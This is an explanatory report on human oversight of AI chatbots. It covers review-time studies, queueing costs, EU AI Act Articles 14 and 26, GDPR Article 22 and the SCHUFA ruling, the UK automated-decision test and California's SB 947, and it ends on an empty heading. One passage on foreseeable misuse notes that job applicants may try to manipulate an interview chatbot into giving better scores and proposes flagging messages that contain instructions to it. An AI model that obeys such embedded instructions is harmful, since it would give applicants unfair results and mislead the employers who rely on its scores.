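The study's most useful finding may be that, without special guidance or training, only 2% of the smaller models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply that the medication might call for some change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Leaving out a question can lead to another exchange of messages, which neither a count of edits nor the time spent on a single reply would measure.

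### Saving the interview instead of the typing

Experts may save more time when the AI does more of the job. In the g-AMIE study, the AI interviewed the patient and a physician later reviewed the case. Vedadi and colleagues report that review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation.

The comparison figure came from an earlier study of AMIE in which physicians did the consultations themselves. The two studies had different physicians and somewhat different tasks, so part of the gap may not be due to the design. Actors played the patients in both studies, and neither study timed the interruptions that are part of a real physician's day.

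A rejected case also takes more time later. The physicians rejected g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of scenarios and asked for a follow-up instead. If each of these led to a full consultation, the total would be 60% + 6.7%, or about two thirds of the original time, and the saving would fall from 40% to about a third. That saving is still worthwhile if the review is good enough, but the evaluators' low ratings make this doubtful.

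Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing human interviewers' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. Shorter notes could save time, but they might leave out information the physician needs.

### Customer support

The best evidence that AI suggestions can speed up a conversation is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. An AI tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average.

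The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. It used an early OpenAI GPT model, further trained on the company's own chats. We can therefore infer little from the 15% about what a current model would do, and a current product might not need a human agent for many of these chats.

The study has a stronger design than most hospital pilots. Agents got access to the tool at different times, partly because only two people ran the training sessions. This let the researchers compare each agent's record before and after access while allowing for changes that affected everyone. They also followed the work for months, long enough for people to learn the tool.

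The agents may have gained more than the doctors because their tool had learned from chats by the company's most effective agents and offered nothing when it had too little relevant data, whereas the New York software drafted a reply to everything. Support chats also averaged about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding the cause of a problem, so a good suggestion could shorten the diagnosis as well as the typing.

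Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept these findings in the version they published in 2025. A company that hires experts for review is therefore choosing the people who are likely to gain least from a draft. An online shop with many new support agents could reasonably expect suggestions to help, but the clinic has less reason to because its clinicians are experienced.

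### How long users wait

The clinic's clinician can review 40 drafts an hour and receives 30. It is tempting to conclude that patients wait 90 seconds, but messages don't arrive at even intervals. Four may come within a minute, and the last of those patients has to wait for the other three. With one reviewer, the mean time from the arrival of a draft to the end of its review, in hours, is

1 / (drafts she can review per hour − drafts that arrive per hour)

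If a clinician can review 40 drafts an hour and 30 arrive, the average delay is 1/(40 − 30) of an hour, or 6 minutes. If 36 arrive, it is 1/(40 − 36) of an hour, or 15 minutes. A fifth more drafts makes the delay two and a half times as long because the clinician has so little spare time to catch up after a rush. If 40 or more arrive every hour, she never catches up.

A second clinician who takes drafts from the same queue reduces the delay sharply. Each is then busy 37.5% of the time, and the mean is

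90 seconds / (1 − 0.375²) ≈ 105 seconds

or about 1 minute 45 seconds, of which only 15 seconds is waiting.

| Reviewers | Drafts per hour | Mean wait plus review | One in 20 takes longer than | Pay per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 min | 18 min | $4.00 |
| 1 | 36 | 15 min | 45 min | $3.33 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 min 45 s | 5 min | $8.00 |

The figures in the last column are higher than 3 dollars because the clinic pays for the whole hour, including the gaps between drafts. A review costs 3 dollars only if the clinician can do other useful work in those gaps, which is hard because they are short and unpredictable.

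These figures use standard assumptions from queueing theory: messages arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 seconds (many short reviews and a few long ones), and clinicians take drafts in order without breaks. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean turnaround time for one clinician at 30 drafts an hour would fall from 6 minutes to 3 minutes 45 seconds. A Monday morning rush would increase the turnaround time.

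The clinic could also use the second clinician to make reviews more careful instead of faster. If both clinicians spent three minutes on each draft, the mean delay would be just under 7 minutes, barely longer than with one clinician working twice as fast. One clinician alone could not spend three minutes on every draft, because she would finish only 20 an hour while 30 arrived. Sending her only the riskier drafts would give her that time and cost less than adding a second clinician.

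#### What the delay does to people

Six minutes is very quick for an answer from a clinic. In the prostate cancer study, patients waited an average of 22.4 hours for a reply from the human care team, and the median wait was 11.7 hours. These times were measured, but for only 158 messages. A patient used to waiting overnight would probably be happy to get an answer in 15 minutes.

In a live chat, the delay applies to each message. If the AI writes ten messages and each takes 6 minutes to clear review, the user spends an hour waiting. With asynchronous review, the interview runs at full speed and the patient waits only once, at the end. While waiting, a pupil in a maths lesson may lose interest within a couple of minutes, and a patient with knee pain may take ibuprofen before the answer comes. None of the studies in this section tested how delay changes what users do. A clinic could reduce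 the danger by immediately sending a fixed message that asks the patient not to take anything new until a clinician replies.

### Finding enough reviewers

Keeping one clinician on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs before holidays and illness. At 120 dollars an hour, this costs about 1.05 million dollars a year. If only five messages arrive per hour at night, each reply costs 24 dollars. The clinic could share night reviewers with other clinics, or have someone on call for flagged messages and hold the rest until morning. A question held from 11 p.m. might wait nine hours, which is fine for a repeat prescription but dangerous if a patient on warfarin has started to bleed.

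Call centres often solve this problem by hiring abroad. Most agents in the customer-support study worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that outsourced agents often work overnight to cover American business hours. A clinic has less freedom to hire abroad if the reviewer needs a local licence.

Vedadi and colleagues say that the number of available clinicians limits services such as Mo, Alan's doctor-supervised chatbot. They don't measure the shortage, but there is good evidence that doctors already have too many messages. Garcia and colleagues cite a 157% rise in patient messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Guo and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,700 physicians in which requests for medical advice were associated with more after-hours work.

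Support agents are easier to find than doctors but harder to keep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. At those rates, turnover adds an average of 6,000 to 12,000 dollars a year to the cost of each post.

Some companies that call full review impossible, such as Grow Therapy, may mean that it is expensive. Reading all 352,649 of its coaching conversations once, at five minutes each, would take about 29,400 hours and cost 3.5 million dollars at the clinic's rate, or 10 dollars a conversation. A company that charges 100 dollars for a therapy session might accept that cost, but one that offers the coach free would not. Hiring enough licensed clinicians could still be difficult, and the reviewing would leave them less time to treat patients.

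#### Tired reviewers

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. The Stanford clinicians felt less exhausted after the pilot, but they could ignore the drafts and had other work to vary their day. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases found the work demanding. Neither study followed clinicians who only approve drafts. A clinician who receives 30 drafts an hour spends 45 minutes of that hour reviewing them, and the clinic would need to measure whether she still catches errors at the end of a shift. Making her review faster would save money, but the harm from the additional errors she misses could easily outweigh the savings.

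### Does slow review send people to unsupervised chatbots?

Critics can argue that mandatory review makes patients less safe if enough of them won't wait for it. A patient who has to wait until morning for a reviewed answer can get an unreviewed one from a general chatbot in seconds, and the clinic's review doesn't protect patients who do this.

The argument is plausible, but none of the studies above measured how many people switch to ChatGPT because a supervised service is slow. Very many people discuss serious problems with ChatGPT, but some of them would have done so anyway, and others use both ChatGPT and a supervised service.

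A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose 1% of the clinic's drafts are harmful and review catches 60% of them, so that 0.4% of reviewed replies are harmful. If a share *d* of patients leaves for a chatbot whose answers are harmful at a rate of *q* percent, review still leaves patients as a whole better off than sending every draft unreviewed as long as

*d* < 0.6 / (*q* − 0.4)

If the outside chatbot is twice as bad as the clinic's AI (*q* = 2), review does net harm only if more than 37% of patients leave. If it is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 13%. If it is just as good, review does net good unless every patient leaves. The case against slow review is therefore strongest where the clinic's AI is much safer than the alternatives and patients are unwilling to wait.

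To find out how impatient its patients are, the clinic could randomly assign their low-risk questions to a fast or a slow queue, then ask them whether they had looked for an answer elsewhere and acted on it. If many in the slow queue had, a second reviewer might be worth the extra 4 dollars a reply.

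## When does EU law require human oversight of an AI system?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. A shop's refund chatbot or an app for practising Spanish will usually fall outside this duty, however many people use it. Unless another law requires human oversight, a company offering such a product can drop expert review if it finds it too slow or too expensive.

Companies outside the EU can have the duty too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act applies to these providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. An American firm whose chatbot interviews job applicants in Madrid therefore has to check whether its product is high-risk.

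### Which chat products are high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and access to public benefits. It can also be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under other EU law. This second group includes many medical devices.

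The table applies these rules to some invented chat products. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Field | Probably high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interviews applicants and scores them | Answers questions about the vacancy |
| Education | Marks an oral exam | Explains how to enrol |
| Public benefits | Recommends whether a claimant qualifies | Explains what a form means |
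| Emergency services | Ranks calls by urgency | Gives out the non-emergency number |
| Medicine | Suggests treatment, if the software needs outside assessment as a medical device | Books appointments |

Tutoring is harder to classify, because the education entry also covers systems that evaluate what students have learned in order to steer their learning. An AI tutor like LearnLM, which uses a pupil's answers to choose its next question, might be covered if an EU school used it, even though it gives no marks.

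Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use. If a company's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows recruiters screening applicants with the product, the system can still be high-risk.

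If a provider presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A literal reading of this position could make an ordinary general assistant high-risk, so its provider has good reason to state the same exclusions in all its materials.

These guidelines may still change. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft in early September. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even then, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, though the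 law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national regulators are likely to follow the Commission's interpretation.

#### A human reviewer does not change the classification

If an employer uses a chatbot to interview job applicants by text and score them from 0 to 100, the system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines even if a recruiter approves every score, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* draws the same conclusion about tools that heavily influence which candidates advance, even where a recruiter formally decides. The employer therefore needs the recruiter's oversight to comply with the AI Act.

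#### Medical chatbots

The invented clinic's chat service is harder to classify. Annex III covers emergency patient triage but not answering questions about medicines. However, if the software's maker intends it to advise particular patients on treatment, it is probably a medical device, and EU device rules usually require an outside body to assess such software. If that assessment is required, the service is high-risk even though Annex III does not list its use.

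The rules for such products could become lighter. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission can then limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the oversight requirements in Article 14. This power does not extend to the clinic's own duties under Article 26.

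The amendments also clarify that a chatbot is not a safety component if it only helps people use a product, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system is meant for one of four limited tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as checking a benefits form for empty fields
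- improving the result of work that a person has finished, such as making an examiner's written feedback easier to read
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, such as finding a teacher whose marks have become unusually harsh, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal rules that an official will need

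The exemption doesn't cover systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, and the European Commission reads it narrowly. A chatbot that sorts a claimant's documents into fixed folders can qualify. If it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", it probably can't, because that is already part of assessing the case. A chatbot that gives an official general information about the rules can also qualify, but one that makes a recommendation on a particular claim goes beyond preparatory work.

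A chatbot that summarises a claimant's interview is a borderline case. Reorganising the answers looks like preparation, but if the official reads only the summary, an omission could easily change the outcome.

The exemption never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The interview chatbot does this whenever it scores an applicant, so its maker can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling the score preparatory. Splitting the product into a transcription tool and a scoring tool wouldn't help either, because the Commission would treat them as one system if together they influence a decision.

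A provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its assessment before launch, give it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty but reduced the information required (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

### What Article 14 requires of the design

Article 14 mostly covers what the provider must build. Its first paragraph requires the provider to design a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. For the interview chatbot, this could be a page that lists current interviews and shows each full transcript with controls beside it. A monthly report of average scores would hardly be enough, because the recruiter couldn't act on any particular interview.

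Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most edits by Eedi's tutors changed the pace or tone of a message, which served a different purpose. The recruiter should look for unfair treatment, such as lower scores for applicants who write in a second language.

Oversight must also address misuse the provider can reasonably foresee. Some applicants will probably try to persuade the chatbot to give them a better score, so the software should flag messages that contain instructions to the chatbot.

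The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, context of use and autonomy. An AI interviewer that sends rejections by itself needs closer oversight than one that only passes scores to a recruiter. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could hold every rejection for two working days, while the instructions could tell the employer to have someone read each transcript with a score near the pass mark. The provider must decide on these measures before putting the system on the market.

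#### Five things the overseer must be able to do

The fourth paragraph of *Article 14* lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the interview chatbot, these abilities could become the following features:

| The overseer must be able to | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Error rates for each type of question, and an alert when average scores suddenly change |
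| Remain aware of automation bias | Some transcripts on which the recruiter gives her own score before she sees the AI's |
| Interpret the output correctly | A plain explanation of what the score measures, with links to the answers behind it |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | A box for the recruiter's own score, and the option of a human interview |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | One button to take over an interview and another to pause them all |

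The Act requires little to counter automation bias. The system must enable people to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, and a permanent on-screen warning might satisfy that requirement. A warning may not help much, since corrupted advice misled even the trained doctors in Pakistan. If the recruiter scores some transcripts before seeing the chatbot's answers, the employer at least learns how often she disagrees with it.

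The stop button has to halt the system "in a safe state". Just freezing the screen during a chat could leave an anxious person not knowing what to do. The interview software should save the applicant's answers, explain what happens next and alert a recruiter to contact her, much as Grow Therapy's tool alerts the therapist when it pauses a chat.

#### The power to intervene

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, but the recruiter must be able to reverse a score or stop an interview. Reviewing outputs before they are sent would give her that power, but so could live monitoring or good escalation rules.

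The person overseeing a hiring chatbot needs to be able to act in time. If the chatbot rejects applicants immediately and the employer fills the post that afternoon, her power to reverse a rejection is of little use. Holding rejections for two days would give her time to step in without requiring her to approve each one.

The fifth paragraph does require approval, but only for remote biometric identification. This means recognising people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The requirement wouldn't apply to an interview chatbot that compares an applicant's face with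 her passport photo, because this only verifies that she is who she claims to be.

The contrast suggests that legislators deliberately left out a general approval requirement. Data protection law can still require more human involvement in a particular decision, so a system with all the features in the table isn't automatically lawful.

### What the deployer has to add

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support described earlier. For the invented employer, this could mean:

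- **Competence:** the recruiter has hired people for similar jobs and knows what the score measures.
- **Training:** she has practised on transcripts that contain known mistakes.
- **Authority:** her account lets her change a score without asking a manager.
- **Support:** she has enough time, and somebody to ask about difficult cases.

Time is likely to be the main problem. If the chatbot interviews 400 applicants, reading every transcript at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. Article 26 sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The employer could let the recruiter read a selection if this fits the provider's instructions and she can still intervene effectively. If the instructions require a person to read every transcript, the employer needs more recruiters or fewer interviews.

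Once the system is running, the deployer has to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a serious enough risk, it has to tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay and suspend use. The employer therefore needs another way to interview people during a suspension, perhaps by telephone. A button that sends a faulty transcript to the provider would help with reporting, as long as the employer removes personal details that the provider doesn't need.

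The Act requires immediate reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the chatbot systematically marked down applicants because of their ethnic origin, the employer might have to report it.

The employer also has to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, which it could do in the chatbot's first message. It has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs should record who changed each score and when, so that the employer can later check whether anyone used the override.

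#### When both sides have to do their part

The provider's duties and the deployer's duties depend on each other. Even an excellent recruiter can't properly check a score against the applicant's answers if the vendor's software shows only the score, or if the employer allows only 20 seconds per applicant. A sensible contract would state which oversight measures the vendor has built in, what the employer must do, and how much time the vendor assumed this would take.

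A deployer can also become a provider by accident. According to the European Commission's draft, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score job applicants may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose in this way. If so, the employer would have to satisfy Article 14 itself.

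The original provider must normally supply documents and technical access in such a case. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a careful provider of a general-purpose chatbot has good reason to specify this. The employer could then have to explain to its recruiters the limits of a system it didn't build and cannot inspect. It would probably be better off buying a product designed for interviews.

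### Teaching staff about AI

Article 4 on AI literacy applies to AI systems at every level of risk and has been in force since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July 2026 amendments, they have instead had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, considering what staff already know and where they use the system. The European Parliament and Council state that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

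A short lesson with real examples of the false promises the chatbot tends to make might be enough for the online shop's support agents. A single generic video about AI for all staff would be harder to defend, because the duty depends on what the staff know and on the context.

Under the softer rule, the employer may not have to guarantee that everyone in its personnel department understands AI, but Article 26 still requires the people it assigns to oversee the interview chatbot to be competent. The amendments did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26.

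### Dates and fines

The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including the interview chatbot, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including the clinic's service if it is a medical device. The rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products.

The high-risk rules apply to products already on the market at the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A chatbot may not stay exempt for long. Researchers replaced the underlying model during the AMIE study in Boston, and if the interview chatbot's maker did the same in 2028, a regulator could reasonably call it a significant change. The maker would then have to comply with the high-risk rules from that point on.

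Deployers that break Article 26 risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance site AI Act Pilot. Providers of systems that violate Article 14 face the same limits. The maximum is the higher figure for most large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The amendments extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros faces a maximum fine of 3 million euros instead of 15 million.

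National authorities will enforce most of these rules. But the Commission's AI Office usually supervises a chat product if the same company makes the general-purpose model it is built on. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

### The missing standard and the Spanish guide

Article 14 doesn't specify how to test whether oversight is effective. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum number of conversations per overseer. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in some of the technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

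The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. In December 2025, Spain's AI regulator described it as still under development (AESIA, 2025). When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they gave the late arrival of standards as one of their reasons. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, separate from its draft guidelines on classification.

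Until these documents arrive, AESIA's guide to Article 14 is a useful substitute. It is not legally binding and predates the July amendments, but these didn't change Article 14. AESIA distinguishes three kinds of involvement:

- *Participation* means that people can intervene in every decision the system makes. AESIA accepts that this is often impossible or undesirable.
- *Control* means that people can intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor how it operates.
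- *Command* means that people oversee its activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it.

The employer could exercise control by letting the recruiter interrupt interviews, and command by deciding that the chatbot will never interview applicants for senior jobs.

AESIA also recommends stricter testing and governance where people are less able to oversee the system. If the employer can't watch interviews live, for instance, it should test the chatbot more thoroughly before launch and have experts read more transcripts afterwards. This is reasonable, though testing can't help an applicant whose interview goes wrong in a way nobody anticipated.

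According to the guide, people must also be able to interpret both the system's reasoning and its results. This is difficult with a language model because its explanation for a score may be convincing but not reflect how it produced the score. The interview software can avoid relying on such explanations by showing the recruiter the applicant's answers and the marking criteria, so that she can judge for herself whether the answers deserve the score.

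One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump. A faulty device misreads the patient's blood, the AI proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. A doctor who saw only the proposed dose might also miss the mistake, since the dose could look sensible for the false reading. The clinic's chat service would have a similar problem if the patient's medication list were out of date and omitted warfarin. The reviewer's screen should therefore show the date of the list's last update and let her ask the patient what he takes now.

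AESIA's practical measures cover the overseer's interface, a governance model and the choice between a human in the loop and one on the loop. They also include "forced error" to raise awareness, which seems similar to planting faulty drafts to test reviewers. In the interview chatbot, the provider could add a tool that inserts invented transcripts with wrong scores, and the employer could decide how often to use it.

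## When can a person insist that a human decide or answer?

Laws other than the AI Act give individuals two rights that are easy to confuse: to have a human take part in a decision about them, and to reach a human during a conversation with a company. The AI Act's oversight duties fall on companies, and they don't entitle an applicant rejected after a chatbot interview to have a recruiter reconsider her case.

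A bank customer could have a human decide her case without having one answer her questions, or the reverse. If an employee studies her loan application and refuses it, a human has taken part in the decision even though they never spoke. If she asks for a person during a chat about a savings account, the employee who joins can explain the account but may have no say in whether the bank accepts her.

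### Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made by software alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

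A refused loan will usually be serious enough for Article 22, while a misleading hint in a maths lesson will not. The clinic's reply about ibuprofen could have grave effects, but Article 22 probably doesn't apply to it because the AI is giving advice and the patient decides what to take.

The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition that nobody has to invoke, even though it is worded as a right. A lender therefore can't defend an unlawful system by pointing out that no applicant objected.

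The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

"Necessary" is a strict standard. A lender whose staff made the same decisions last year might struggle to show that it now needs software to make them without human involvement.

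A company that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. If the company relies on a law instead, that law sets the safeguards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a page from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, mentions human intervention as a safeguard that may apply.

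The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. Even under an exception, the company may base the decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. This matters more for a chatbot than for a form, because people volunteer information in conversation. An applicant who explains missed payments by mentioning her cancer treatment has given the lender health data it never asked for. If the software then scores the whole conversation, the lender may have broken the rule by accident. The lender could reduce this risk by scoring only the answers it needs.

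### How a score became a decision: the SCHUFA case

Companies often buy a score from another business and let their own staff make the final decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A consumer was refused credit because of his SCHUFA score, which estimates how likely a person is to meet future payments. He asked for information about the logic behind the score and for his data to be erased, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, given that another company decides whether to lend.

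The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person (the law firm Michalsons sets out the ruling in full). The judges noted that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, this is enough to make the score an automated decision even where bank staff took part.

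If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand the safeguards from anyone, even though a computer had in effect settled his application. SCHUFA could decline to explain its score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. The bank could also say that an employee made the decision.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German law provided a valid exception. The ruling also gives no percentage at which a company starts to draw "strongly" on a score.

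### When a chatbot assesses and an employee decides

Suppose a lender buys a chatbot that interviews loan applicants, scores them and recommends whether to accept or refuse each one. An employee makes the final decision on 200 applications in seven working hours, which leaves her about two minutes for each. Over a month, the chatbot recommends 1,000 refusals and she overturns five.

This arrangement creates two risks under Article 22. The employee's involvement may be so slight that the lender's decision is solely automated despite her click. The chatbot's vendor may also be in SCHUFA's position, because it calculates a score on which the lender draws strongly, and it would then need its own exception and safeguards. If the lender built the chatbot itself, the SCHUFA ruling applies less clearly because there is no outside company, but the lender still has to show that the employee contributes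 something to the decision.

An overturn rate of 0.5% suggests, but doesn't prove, that the employee isn't thinking about the recommendations. If only five of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a careful employee would also have overturned five. The lender could learn more by checking whether she opens the transcripts, has information the chatbot lacked, and may depart from its advice without asking a manager. It could also plant some clearly wrong refusals. If she approved 18 out of 20 of those, the lender would find it very hard to argue that she had considered the applications.

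### The UK test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new provisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026, the date set in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful" human involvement, but merely clicking to approve a decision isn't enough. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The lender's chatbot profiles applicants by evaluating their reliability, so a two-minute check would be harder to defend there than if the software had only looked up an address. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular arrangements count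 as meaningful involvement.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who could open every file but never does would therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. Under the ordinary test, an employee at the lender who did the same would probably not be enough.

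The bigger change is that a UK lender generally no longer needs one of the three exceptions, which still apply in the EU, before its chatbot can refuse loans alone. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions similar to the EU's remain for health and other sensitive data, so a British lender could face the same problem with the applicant who mentions her cancer treatment. The Act also bars solely automated decisions when the company relies on a new legal ground for using the data, called "recognised legitimate interests".

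The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance about these rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). An accompanying ICO assessment found that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The regulator spoke with 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate it are probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers. Inside Privacy reports that many of them called their tools "decision-support", although there was often no meaningful human involvement. A sample of 30 is too small to establish how common the problem is across the country, but it does show that an employer can sincerely believe its staff are making decisions that are actually made by software.

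### California's law on dismissals

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it does not protect job applicants from interview chatbots.

Suppose an online shop in California uses software that reads its support agents' chats, scores each agent and recommends dismissing those with low scores. The statute, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces it, treats two levels of reliance differently:

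- The shop may not rely "solely" on the system to discipline or dismiss anyone.
- If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

To corroborate the score, the human can use the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the agent's work, or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the shop may not use it for the decision.

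This is more concrete than a requirement of "meaningful" involvement, but the reviewer may use the same data as the software. She could then confirm that an agent's chats were slow without learning that he handled all the most difficult customers. A reviewer who also read some of the chats would be far more likely to notice this.

The shop must give a dismissed agent a separate written notice stating that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom he can contact. He can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the system used. If the case goes to court or to the state's Labor Commissioner, and the evidence shows that the shop used such a system, the shop must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

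The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. If checking a dismissal takes a manager an hour at 60 dollars, skipping the check saves money only if the chance of a penalty is below 12%. The employer risks more than the penalty, since a court can also award punitive damages and legal costs. But the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, whereas an earlier draft would have let workers sue. A union can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

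Employers and courts will probably argue over the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define it. If the shop gives the score a 40% weight and four other factors 15% each, the score has the largest weight but less than half of the total. European courts face a similar difficulty with "draws strongly".

The definition of an automated decision system could also cause disputes. It covers software that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. A language model that summarised an agent's chats in two pages of prose, without recommending anything, might not meet the definition, even if a manager dismissed the agent based entirely on the summary.

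The law is narrow partly because an earlier attempt failed. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that he considered too broad (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The bill would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Newsom also said that forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency would deal with part of the problem. The new law leaves that agency's rules on automated decision technology in place for businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act, so a large employer may have to comply with both the law and the rules.

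### Reaching a person during a conversation

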